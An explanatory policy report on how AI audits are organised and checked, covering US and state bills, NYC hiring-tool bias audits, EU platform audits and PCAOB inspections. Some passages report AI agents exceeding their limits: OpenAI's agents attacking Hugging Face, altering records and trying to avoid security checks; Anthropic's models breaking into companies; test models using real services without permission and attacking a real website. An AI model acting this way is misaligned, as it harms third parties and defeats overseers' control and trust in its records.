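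Security is a good reason to keep some results secret. A report that lists the hacking tasks a model completed, or the safeguards that failed, could help attackers before the developer has fixed anything. It could also show foreign governments how far American models have advanced. Government testers may use classified information about weapons or past attacks, and a detailed account of their tests could expose it.

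These reasons apply much less to the framework. Readers need it to find out which models the government reviews, what it looks for, and who decides whether a model has passed. Without it, they learn almost nothing from a company's statement that its model went through a federal review. Parts of the framework might be sensitive too, for example if it set a precise threshold that a developer could train its model to stay just under. The White House could withhold those parts and publish the rest, much as ISED recommends for test questions.

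Reviews by other countries could partly make up for American secrecy, since a foreign institute can publish when the US government doesn't. But Semafor also reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing, which raised fears in the UK that only the US government would review frontier models. If that happened, it alone would decide what people in every country learned from official tests.

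American policy has shifted since then, though mostly on reviews by private evaluators. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The government's own testers may have become less independent. In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press story, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), about the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears to be CAISI under a new name. CAISSI is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

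This reporting line could have innocent uses, such as getting an urgent warning to the president's staff quickly. But it also gives political staff a chance to see an awkward finding early and discourage its publication. A reader who sees no public report on a model can't tell whether the centre found nothing, something too dangerous to print, or something the White House preferred not to discuss.

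## Who is accountable under each way of organising audits?

Every reviewer answers to somebody, but often not to the people who rely on the findings. Governments can pressure their own testers, and companies can stop inviting evaluators they dislike. What happens after a reviewer wrongly clears a dangerous model, or correctly warns about one, depends largely on who hired the reviewer and what the law requires.

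### Six arrangements

| Arrangement | Who selects the reviewer | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What the reviewer risks by being wrong | Who has to act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The company | The company | The company | Their job, while the company faces any lawsuit | Management, if it agrees |
| Evaluator invited by the developer | The developer | The developer, donors or both | Both sides, though the developer can refuse | Reputation and future invitations | Nobody, unless the developer has promised to |
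| Commercial auditor | The audited company | The audited company | The company, or the law that requires the audit | A lawsuit from the client, and sometimes from others who relied on the report | The company, and a regulator if the company broke a law |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government, often by agreement with the developer | Criticism from ministers and legislators | A separate regulator, if one has the power |
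| Licensed private verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | Usually the developer | The law and the licensing agency | Its licence, and a lawsuit in extreme cases | The developer has to respond, and the government may step in |
| Uninvited outsider | Nobody | An employer, a grant or the outsider | The outsider | A lawsuit or a closed account, even if the finding is right | Nobody |

These are typical cases, and real reviews often mix them. The row on licensed verifiers is based on a bill before the US Congress, because no such system exists for frontier AI yet.

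Internal auditors usually have the best access and the least protection. *Outsider Oversight* cites Google, which dismissed researchers on its own AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models. But a company can act on an internal finding the same day, because nobody has to negotiate access first.

An invited evaluator such as METR can refuse to change its conclusions, but it can't make the developer act on them. If it wrongly cleared a model, people harmed by the model would probably struggle to sue METR, because it had promised them nothing. A commercial auditor owes its client careful work, but an overly favourable audit rarely harms the client. If an auditor misses a bias in a hiring tool, the bias harms rejected applicants, who have no contract with the auditor.

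Government institutes don't need the developer's money, but they can still test for the wrong things. For years the US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software without comparing its accuracy across demographic groups. It made that comparison only around 2019, after an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League, published its own audit. Some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

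The Algorithmic Justice League could choose its own question because it did not work for anyone in the industry. Outside auditors like it have prompted lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls, although no company has to act on their findings. These auditors also take the greatest personal risk. *Outsider Oversight* reports that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising.

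### Lessons from other industries

*Outsider Oversight* also reviews research on audits in other fields, including company accounts and restaurant kitchens. The evidence is strongest on who selects and pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to choose a lenient one, and emissions-testing stations that fail cars lose customers. Stations with more opportunity to sell drivers other services are also more likely to pass cars that should fail. An AI auditor that hopes to sell consulting to the developer has a similar incentive to be lenient.

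Familiarity has a similar effect. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. But studies of rules that force financial auditors to rotate have had mixed results, partly because a newcomer has to learn the client's business. That could take a long time in AI, given that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed three visits just to find out what was missing from their data.

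Every third-party audit system in the survey gave auditors some access to confidential information, so companies that refuse access by citing trade secrecy are asking for unusual treatment. Access is less useful if the company controls what auditors see and hear. One study found that audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Patients in 205 English hospitals noticed cleaner wards during inspection periods.

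Wherever the audited party chose and paid a third-party auditor, an official body had accredited or recognised that auditor. AI auditing has no established equivalent. Without such safeguards, a third-party audit "may be functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one, especially if the company also controls scope and access and is required to do little afterwards.

The survey is selective, by its own account, and examines each feature separately, although access may help only if the auditor is also independent. Still, the studies of how auditors are paid and selected reach similar conclusions in several unrelated industries, and AI companies are probably not an exception.

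### When someone can sue the auditor

An auditor gives false assurance by telling people that something meets a standard when it doesn't. Financial auditors can be liable for this, and AI auditors could be too. But a claimant would first have to show that the auditor was wrong, which is hard unless the audit report stated its criteria.

Suppose an auditor reports that a hiring tool passes women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men. If the data show that women pass at only 70% of the men's rate, the auditor was wrong, and a court can ask whether a competent auditor would have noticed. If the report had said only that the tool was "fair", each side could bring an expert with a different definition of fairness. Even with clear criteria, a claimant usually has to show that the auditor was careless or dishonest and that this caused a loss. A rejected applicant who never saw the report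 may find it difficult to show that the auditor's conduct caused their loss.

The threat of a lawsuit gives auditors a reason to read more logs, keep better records and refuse a client's flattering wording, but it can also make them report less. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) relays a suggestion that, if auditors could be liable, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. A second reviewer can check such answers more easily. But NTIA also wanted auditors to ask whether a system is fit for its purpose and whether its risks are low enough, and a cautious auditor would rather not answer either question. That auditor might confirm that a hiring tool meets the four-fifths rule but leave out a suspicion that it gives lower scores to applicants with foreign accents, because nobody had asked about accents.

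Liability can also drive auditors out of the market. If an auditor charges $300,000 for a review and estimates a 1% chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit over it, the expected loss is $1 million, more than three times the fee. Insurance could spread the risk, but Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that insurers have little basis for pricing it until courts and legislators settle whether the evaluator, the developer or the user is liable. Fathom has an interest in protecting evaluators because it campaigns for private verification, but two practitioners it interviewed also wanted better insurance or legal protection.

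### Illinois requires an annual audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, but the developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

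The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, which include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the plan is good, and the same is true of the outside review in Anthropic's own policy.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. Under the strictest version of these rules, an auditor could leave with almost no evidence for a second auditor to check. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it offers a model, plus five years, but the Act sets no such rule for the auditor's working papers.

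The report must describe the audit's method, name the staff involved and disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. State officials can also ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version.

The penalties fall on the developer, which can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include skipping the audit and breaking its own plan. The developer doesn't have to adopt the auditor's recommendations, but a report of serious deviations would give the state's attorney general evidence for a case. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who gives false assurance and creates no new right for private citizens to sue. It leaves existing law in place, though, so a dishonest auditor could still face an ordinary claim for fraud.

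### California's reporting gap and the European code

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois modelled much of its Act on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, neither of which requires audits. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2026), considers the three laws otherwise very similar. All three require developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.

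Only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the attack appears to have fallen outside its reporting duty. The Illinois wording shows how that can happen under laws of this type. A critical safety incident is one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
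- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody is known to have died or been hurt. The fourth definition comes closest to covering this incident, because the agents had altered records and tried to avoid security checks. But for it to apply, someone would have to decide that this behaviour showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer would be the first to make that judgement.

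Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about that summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Their argument is less convincing for the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face's own security team had noticed and could have disclosed. It fits Anthropic's case better, since Anthropic's models had broken into three companies months earlier and nobody noticed until Anthropic went back through its records.

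The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models promises evaluators "appropriate" access. It also specifies when developers need an independent assessment, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Signing the code is voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie also wrote that there was not yet a suitable way to fund these assessments, so many small evaluators risked depending on the companies they assess.

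### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create the licensed verifiers in the table. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees the same day.

The bill would require two kinds of review. Large developers would need an annual audit much like the Illinois one, including the restrictions on notes and copying. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safety plan and practices are adequate, which the Illinois audit does not assess.

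The bill defines "adequate" as reducing catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model meets this standard, since they would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against benefits such as faster medical research. The Commerce Department would have to approve each verifier's methods in advance, which should at least let readers see how the verifier reached its answer.

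The verifier would get better terms than the Illinois auditor. The developer could impose only narrowly tailored security rules, and the report would have to describe any important limit on access. The developer and the verifier would both keep the full report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The department could also order another assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Legal texts rarely provide for checking a review.

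Verifiers would report at least every six months. The government and the developer would receive each report at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it before the government saw it. The public would get a redacted copy within 30 days. State or federal officials who thought the redactions too broad could ask the department to review them, but journalists couldn't use freedom of information law to get the redacted parts.

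After receiving a report, the developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the response was enough. The developer wouldn't have to carry out every recommendation. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The bill would also close much of the reporting gap, because losing control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

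#### The verifier's immunity

The bill largely replaces lawsuits with the threat of losing a licence. If a model that a verifier had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue the verifier only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion in the same catastrophe couldn't sue the verifier, even for lying.

This would solve the problem of the $300,000 review with a $1 million expected loss. It would also remove most of the financial pressure to be careful, so much would depend on whether the department was willing to revoke licences. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had assessed turned out to have inadequate protection, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. That rule is sensible, but it could lead verifiers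 to recommend every remedy they can think of, leaving the developer to guess which warnings were serious. Auditors under the threat of lawsuits tend to have the opposite problem and say too little.

If Congress passes the bill, the Illinois audits may never begin. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the bill would override state rules on auditing frontier developers, including SB 315.

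### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have independent evaluators check developers' models and notify the Commerce Department of any imminent risk within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Evaluators would register with the department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

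Evaluators wouldn't need a licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The studies of car inspections suggest that his concern is justified.

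The evidence for licensing is weaker than the critics imply. *Outsider Oversight* found mixed results for it in other professions, including several studies in which stricter or looser rules for accountants made no meaningful difference to quality. It warned that licences could reduce the supply of AI auditors, and favoured accreditation by a professional body. But it strongly supported training and common standards, and Anthropic's draft required no outside check of either. The FRONTIER Act's licence also does more than an accountant's, because it covers the verifier's methods and depends partly on how the assessed models turn out.

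An evaluator's warning would also carry less weight under Anthropic's draft. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Courts protect companies from arbitrary officials, and Anthropic has had its own conflicts with the US government. But a judge with no technical staff might have only a few days to assess a warning that took the evaluator months to reach. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

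### When the testers cause the incident

In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in which outside testers' set-ups had let its models go beyond the intended boundaries. The UK AI Security Institute had given models internet access to make a hacking test realistic, but hadn't specified what they were allowed to do with it. Some used real outside services without permission. A testing company called Irregular misconfigured a test that was meant to be offline, and a model attacked a real website, treating it as part of the exercise. Some of the incidents also involved other developers' models.

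The testers handled most of the response themselves. The institute detected the activity through its monitoring three days after the test began. Its staff contained the problem within about an hour and told OpenAI six days later. Irregular paused its tests, began repairs and investigated the damage. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access and monitoring. OpenAI's account mentions no fine, compensation or independent inquiry, so outsiders have to rely on the testers' own findings about the extent of the damage.

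Responsibility was hard to assign because the two sides shared control. OpenAI had supplied the models, the testers ran the computers, and the tests used weaker safeguards than the public versions have, so each side could reasonably blame the other. Illinois's definition wouldn't cover a break-in of this size, and the state's reporting duty falls on developers rather than testers.

If courts read the FRONTIER Act literally, it would treat such accidents strangely. Its immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, so the owner of one hacked website could still sue a careless verifier, but the verifier might be immune if the same mistake caused $2 billion of damage.

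### Private verifiers and how to pay them

The main argument for private verifiers is that governments lack the staff to do the work. Freedman and Hadfield point out that most expertise in frontier AI safety is now at the developers, and think that guaranteed demand would draw engineers and security researchers into independent firms. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation adds that licensed verifiers can adapt as models change, whereas technical standards written into law cannot. This matters because a test can become too easy within months. Freedman runs Fathom, so he is not neutral, but governments do lack the staff.

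The main argument against licensed verifiers is capture, in which a verifier comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. Under the FRONTIER Act the developer would choose its own verifier, and only a handful of companies are big enough to need one. A verifier that lost one of these clients could lose a third of its income. The licensing agency might also hesitate to revoke a licence. If only three firms had licences and the law required every large developer to have a verifier, revoking one licence could leave the other two firms with more work than they could do. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, report every year on whether verifiers were still independent, which could reveal capture but wouldn't prevent it.

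To remove the temptation, Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and estimate that the largest companies would pay $10 million to $50 million. Evaluators would have to move on from a company after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

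This proposal has the most direct experimental support, since the randomised trial with environmental auditors also used a common pool. It would also cost far less than Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend on embedded evaluation. But a fund can't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the developer. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to help set up the fund with voluntary contributions, so a company that disliked its evaluator could threaten to stop paying. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, and could be combined with the FRONTIER Act's licences if Congress let the fund, rather than the developer, choose the verifier.

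## What has been found when audits were themselves checked?

Illinois won't require audits of frontier developers before 2028, so most of the evidence on how reliable mandatory audits are comes from other fields. Researchers and officials have re-examined bias audits of hiring tools in New York City, compliance audits of large online platforms in the European Union, and audits of company accounts in the United States.

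As recently as 2022, AI auditing had little of this kind to examine. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock and colleagues (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, surveyed 152 practitioners, and interviewed ten industry leaders. They concluded that AI audits were poorly defined, and that without common standards outsiders would struggle to verify a company's claim that its product had been audited.

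### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. It does not set a pass mark for the audit. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, employers must also notify candidates and post a summary of the audit on their websites.

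The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the most-selected group to get the impact ratio. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. That is below the four-fifths (0.80) rule of thumb, but Local Law 144 lets the employer keep using the tool as long as it publishes the ratio.

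The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends on whom the auditor counts. The rules permit each of the choices below.

| Choice | Example | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out applicants who didn't state their sex | There were 100 of them, all women | Reported as 0.75, but really between 0.68 (none selected) and 0.91 (all selected) |
| Pooling data with another employer | The other employer has as many applicants and selects 40% of both sexes | 0.88 |
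| Leaving out a very small group | Two racial groups have rates of 40% and 30%, and a third, with under 2% of applicants, has a rate of 60% | For the 30% group, 0.75 without the third group and 0.50 with it |

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are equally likely to score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 140 of those are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

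Employers may also leave out data from particular periods if they disclose the omission. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

#### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

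The study doesn't show that the 95% of employers with no posted audit were breaking the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided, as the law allows, that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to count, or might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but not that it didn't. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent to applicants.

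The published results looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but employers have an obvious reason to, because a low ratio doesn't violate Local Law 144 but could help a rejected applicant sue under federal discrimination law.

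#### Reading the audits

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every bias audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits and published the results as a single dataset with the code that produced it.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier study's nine low ratios in 386, because it counts audits rather than ratios. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ones could have been spread across most of the reports. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and later collection. All of the low ratios involved race, or race and sex together, so an auditor who tested only for sex would have missed them.

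Missing data was a bigger problem than low ratios. In 83% of audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues used the method behind the first row of the table above to calculate how far this could move each ratio. If all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, which the researchers acknowledge is an extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure would be 28% if the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones.

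Some audits contained little evidence about the tool. The rules allow invented "test data" where an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Other audits contained errors, such as a selection rate that didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Anyone can catch such an error when the published table includes the underlying counts, which is a reason to require them.

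Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports that different employers had posted. Audits of HireVue's tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed likely to use the same analysis. This is legal because employers may pool their data, but a reader interested in one employer's hiring can't tell how much of that employer's data went into the figures.

One auditor stated in its reports whether each tool had "passed", even when the auditor didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. The researchers found no published report in which this auditor failed a tool.

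The dataset may also be the only lasting record of some audits. Employers often overwrote the old report by posting the new year's report at the same web address, and the city keeps no public collection of the reports. One report disappeared from a website before Gerchick and colleagues had saved a copy.

#### The auditors and the city

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 practitioners and experts. Auditors had great difficulty getting data, because the law puts the duty on employers, while the companies that sell the tools often hold the data and have no obligation to the auditor. The practitioners also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Not every auditor with a published report agreed to an interview, so the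 sample may be missing those with the most to hide.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reached similar conclusions about the data in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They list data reliability and the choice of metrics among the law's weaknesses. Both work for Eticas, a firm that sells software for these audits.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, its AI hiring law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and the city's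 compliance reviews inaccurate.

The Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, said the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. Null compliance was therefore a problem for the official enforcer too. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. DCI sells these audits, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement. It also produced all the reports in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicated results.

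The Comptroller checked the city's work, while Wright, Gerchick and their colleagues checked the auditors' work using only published summaries. None of them could recalculate an impact ratio from the applicants' records, so outsiders don't know how many of the published ratios are right.

### Large online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The auditors check compliance with dozens of obligations, including handling complaints and reducing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content.

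They have to reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute degree of confidence. The profession's weaker alternative is limited assurance, in which the auditor does less work and reports only that they found nothing to suggest a problem. No percentage defines either level. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, note that the European Commission's audit rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but set no thresholds, which leaves much to the auditor's judgement.

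#### What the auditors concluded

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms covered, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

| Opinion on individual obligations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions were much harsher. In 2025, 19 of 23 services got a negative opinion, because a service can fail overall by falling short on just a few of its many obligations. Only the pornographic site Stripchat got a fully positive one.

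Some of the improvement in the table may not be real, because the percentages in each column exclude obligations on which auditors reached no conclusion. If auditors would give negative opinions on 11 of 100 obligations but decline to judge five of those 11, the negative share drops from 11% to about 6% (6 of 95), even though no platform has changed anything. KPMG's analysis does not show that this happened on such a scale, but auditors did decline to judge some of the most contested obligations.

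Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes guidance from an industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. It advised auditors to withhold a conclusion in many cases where the European Commission was already investigating the same obligation. The stated reason was that the Commission might have evidence the auditor hadn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Readers therefore get no independent opinion where there is most reason to suspect a breach.

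FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ignored this guidance and was the only auditor to give negative opinions on managing systemic risk. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission might disagree with them, and hired BDO for the second round. BDO withheld its conclusions where the Commission was investigating. X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit rules require companies to rotate auditors. But of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress switched auditors.

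#### Like cases, different treatment

X, Facebook and Instagram were all under several Commission investigations in 2025. KPMG reports that X's auditor responded by giving a negative overall opinion, although every conclusion it had reached on individual obligations was positive or positive with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram responded by giving no overall opinion. A reader who compared only the overall results would think X had done worse than Facebook and Instagram.

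Solarova and colleagues compared how auditors tested the same duties in the first round of audits at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One duty is to let users change how the service recommends content. At YouTube, EY reported that it had looked at recommendations before and after changing the settings. At Facebook and Instagram, EY reported only that the settings existed and were easy to reach. At TikTok, KPMG said it couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems during the year, and it reached a negative conclusion.

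TikTok may therefore have got the worst result because its auditor was the most candid about what it didn't know. TikTok may instead have kept poorer records than the others, which would make the negative conclusion fair. The published reports don't show which explanation is correct.

The audits also differed on what a platform must know about its users' ages. The DSA bans showing ads based on profiling to anyone the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. At Meta, EY accepted users' stated age as the test, which fails when a child lies about their age. At YouTube, EY reported that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that the service could tell minors from adults, but it gave no accuracy figure, so readers cannot tell how many minors the service would miss.

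#### What outsiders could not verify

Solarova and colleagues worked from public versions without the confidential annexes, so they could compare what auditors said they did but not confirm that the auditors had done it. KPMG found that some reports didn't consistently state how the auditor had tested each obligation. X (2025) published a fuller report than some, with an appendix that lists each test and its result but not the evidence behind them.

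Outsiders can sometimes test the platform instead. Solarova and colleagues cite researchers who set up TikTok accounts that never commented on anything. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed these accounts. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations to check whether its recommendations were transparent would have been misled. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to use such simulated accounts routinely.

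The third round is now coming out. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, published on 1 December before all the reports were available, Scott and Jahangir (2026) found that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would threaten adults' privacy and push people to less safe sites. A negative opinion evidently doesn't force a platform to change, although the Commission can use it as evidence. Scott and Jahangir also warn that the reports don't show whether users are safe. According to the Dutch magazine Compact, this round also covers a code of conduct on disinformation for the first time, which will complicate comparisons with earlier years.

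### Company accounts in the United States

The PCAOB, whose rule on audit files came up earlier, also inspects the auditors. It visits firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) describes much of the process:

1. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, mostly the riskier ones and a few at random.
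2. They examine selected parts of each file, most often the work on revenue, and put their criticisms to the firm in writing.
3. The firm replies, and later has 30 days to challenge the draft report before the PCAOB's board.
4. After the board approves the report, the firm has 30 days to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, to review it.
5. The PCAOB publishes the report, except for criticisms of the firm's general quality controls.

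The firm can keep those last criticisms private by fixing the problems within 12 months. If it doesn't, the PCAOB publishes them, as it did in September 2026 for two earlier reports.

#### The latest rates

A serious deficiency, listed in "Part I.A" of an inspection report, means the auditor hadn't gathered enough appropriate evidence to support its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest rates of these deficiencies at the six largest firms, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

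| Firm | Audits inspected in 2025 | Deficient in 2023 | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 64 | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 64 | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 64 | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 64 | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 27 | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 29 | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Rates are higher outside this group. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that the PCAOB found problems in 39% of all audits it inspected in 2024. Inspectors faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

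The PCAOB (2026) says in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency in an audit doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts are materially misstated, except where it found the audit opinion itself to be incorrect. The auditor may have signed off correct accounts without doing enough to know that they were correct. An AI evaluator who reports the right score but has lost half the transcripts is in the same position.

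The rates also don't estimate how many of a firm's audits are deficient, because inspectors favor audits that are more likely to have problems. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, warns against using the rates to rank firms or compare years. Its members benefit from that warning, but it is right about how the audits are sampled.

#### A better result or a softer inspector?

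The four largest firms' combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The writer on CLS Blue Sky Blog is sceptical, and puts the odds of a fall this large happening by chance at about 1 in 14,000.

In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The PCAOB had published a study explaining the previous year's improvement, but not this much bigger one. The four reports were also dated up to two months apart, whereas all four had the same date a year earlier. The writer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but admits this is speculation. Readers can't rule out either explanation from the published reports, because the law keeps the draft findings and the firms' objections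 confidential. A firm may show them to its clients' audit committees, and Congress could probably demand them.

The PCAOB could also have picked easier audits in 2025. That would produce the same drop without any improvement by the firms or pressure from above, and the 1-in-14,000 calculation doesn't rule that out.

### What made a second look possible

| Who checked | What they had | What they could find | What they couldn't settle |
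|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in New York | Published summaries of bias audits | Missing data, arithmetic errors, misleading methods | Whether the ratios matched the applicants' records, and what unpublished audits contained |
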